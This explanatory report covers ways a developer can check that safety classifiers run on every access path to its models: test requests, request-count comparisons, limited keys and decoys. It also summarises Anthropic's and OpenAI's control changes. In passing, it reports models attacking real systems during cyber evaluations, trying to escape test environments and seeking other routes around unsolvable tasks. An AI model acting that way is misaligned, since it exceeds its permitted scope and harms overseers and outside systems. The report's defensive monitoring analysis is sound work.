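Once a developer has a list of paths, it can regularly send each one a request that the classifiers should block. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends this for filters generally, and says to treat a filter as broken as soon as a test gets through. For a blocking classifier, the test could work like this:

1. A program signs in the way an ordinary user of that path would, with the same kind of account and the same flags.
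2. It sends a question that the classifier should block.
3. It checks that the classifier blocked the question, and that the alert reached the place where reviewers would look for it.
4. If either check fails, it notifies an engineer or closes the path.

The program has to find the classifier's own record of the block. A refusal in the answer isn't enough, because the model may have refused by itself while the classifier was off.

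The test question must also be harmless if the model answers it. A developer could invent a pathogen and train the classifier to treat it as a real weapon, so that a failed test would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. This would only check that the classifier was running, so red-teamers would still have to test whether it recognised real dangers.

Classifiers make mistakes, so testing each path with a single question would cause too many false alarms. If a working classifier misses 5% of test questions and the developer tests 100 paths a day, one question per path would cause about five false alarms a day. The developer could instead send three differently worded questions per path and raise an alarm only when all three get through. If the misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm on each path would then be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which averages one false alarm every 80 days.

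These tests work well when a whole path has lost its classifiers, as the contractor platforms had. They are much worse at finding a partial fault. If one bad server let 1% of a path's requests skip the classifiers, the developer would need to send about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of reaching that server at least once. The tests also can't find a gap on a path that isn't on the list.

### Comparing requests answered with requests checked

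A developer can find unlisted paths by counting requests at the model itself. Each day it would calculate

U = S − C − E

where S is the number of requests the model answered, C is the number of those that the classifiers checked, and E is the number that skipped the classifiers under a valid exemption. The unexplained remainder, U, should be close to zero. A forgotten platform adds to S but not to C or E, so its traffic appears in U even if nobody knows that the platform exists.

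The calculation is reliable only if exemptions are counted correctly. If the developer counted every request with an internal-use flag as exempt, E would include all of the contractors' 400,000 daily exchanges, and U would stay at zero. Those exchanges would show up in U only if E were limited to requests from people or systems named in the register.

Crashes and repeated requests will cause small mismatches, which a developer may ignore. A developer that served 500 million requests a day and ignored any mismatch below 0.1% would overlook the contractors' exchanges, which would make up only 0.08% of the total. Counting separately for each service that calls the model would make the gap hard to miss, because all the traffic from the contractor platforms would be unexplained.

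### Vetting and keys that match the work

Vetting all contractors to the same standard would be expensive, and most don't need thorough vetting. While the classifiers are on, even a contractor who converses freely with the model has roughly the same access as the public. Thorough vetting is worth the cost for red-teamers who work with the classifiers off, because they have the same access as an exempted customer. If 1% of the 50,000 contractors needed such access, the developer would have to run 500 thorough checks. The checks would not reveal every bad intention, so the developer would also need to review what these people asked the model.

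API keys can be limited in a similar way, so that the server accepts each key only for the models named on it and only for a short time. If the key that contractors obtained in April 2026 had been limited to their assigned models, they could not have used it to access Claude Mythos Preview. A one-hour limit alone might have helped less, because they could have used the same flaw to get a new key every hour.

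Anthropic makes privileged users of its cloud systems sign in again every hour, according to ai.rud.is. These sign-ins are separate from the keys that software uses to call a model, so those keys may not expire as quickly. Short-lived keys complicate long agent tasks because a system has to renew the keys automatically, and a thief who controls that system can renew them too.

A developer can also plant decoy keys that honest users have no reason to try, so any attempt to use one reveals a thief. Anthropic's 2024 plans included similar decoys, such as fake model weights.

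### How soon would each control have found the contractor gap?

The table assumes that Anthropic had introduced each control by May 2025. The times are estimates based on how the controls work.

| Control | When it would have stopped or exposed the gap | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Server that rejects unchecked requests | Before the first answer | The flag alone doesn't count as an exemption |
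| Exemptions that expire after 90 days | By August 2025 | Someone reviews the renewal carefully |
| Receipts that list active classifiers | Within days | Someone searches for missing classifiers |
| List of access paths | At launch | The list includes the contractor platforms |
| Daily test requests | Within a day | The tests go through those platforms |
| Daily comparison of counts | Within a day | Contractors don't count as exempt |
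| Better vetting and limited keys | Not at all | They could only have reduced the harm |

Most of these controls would have failed if Anthropic had treated the contractors as internal users who were allowed to skip the classifiers. The receipts would have shown that the classifiers were off, and a reviewer would have thought this was correct. Exemptions that name people and purposes would have made that mistake harder to make, because someone would have had to justify giving 50,000 people Anthropic hadn't vetted unfiltered answers about pathogens.

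Daily tests would probably have been the easiest way to find this gap, since they need only a few requests per path. Comparing counts takes more engineering but can also reveal a path that nobody thought to test. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* warns that both methods make everyday systems more complicated, so a developer should probably start with the paths that lead to its most dangerous models.

### What Anthropic has put in place

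Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 describes changes it made after its models attacked real systems during cyber evaluations. By the time of the post, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated systems and extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

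As part of a wider security drive, the developer had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. These identity checks could also help with an inventory of access paths, because knowing which service sent each request makes it easier to count requests by service.

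Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, keep API keys outside the test environment, and verify the set-up before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the test environment beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when it isn't.
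- List the permitted targets and actions, and word limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains useful if someone leaves a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model continuously, and end the test if it goes outside the permitted scope.

Checking the set-up before every evaluation would very likely have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, which involved a connection that should have been closed. The practices are less definite about tests that need the internet, like the one at the UK's AI Security Institute. For those, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations under these practices and says it follows them internally too.

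Other measures were still unfinished at the end of August. Anthropic was building the controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It had resumed most of its training, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. It had also promised similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

The post doesn't mention the human feedback platforms, test requests or comparisons of traffic counts. Anthropic may use such checks without disclosing them. The measures it announced would mostly catch misbehaving agents, which would look very different from a contractor quietly asking questions about a pathogen.

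To make these changes, Anthropic not only reassigned product engineers but also took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their normal work. The drive began the same month the contractor gap closed, but the post doesn't connect the two.

### What OpenAI has changed

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring that examines a whole series of actions rather than each one separately, and gave users more control.

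In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further work on monitoring and containment throughout training. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI stops the process that caused a security alert if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The article also lists slower training cycles among the drawbacks of the controls.

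A time limit like this would also be useful for access paths. If a path lost its classifiers and nobody could explain why within 30 minutes, the developer would close it. On the contractor platforms, about 8,300 exchanges would have gone through in that time. The rule would be most disruptive when the alarm was false, so a developer would need reliable tests before applying it to a product with many customers.

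### Progress since September

Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company finished developing its internal red-teaming on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic had wanted the red-teaming to become better than its bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks. The work should help Anthropic improve the classifiers it runs, but not find paths where no classifier is running.

A more relevant goal of Anthropic's is to log all critical AI development and search the logs with AI, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state in its policy. Anthropic plans to reach this by the time its models can automate AI research, so it hasn't promised to have such logs now. The logs might include contractors' work, depending on how broadly Anthropic defines critical development. They would help expose another gap like the contractors' only if they also recorded which safeguards were running.
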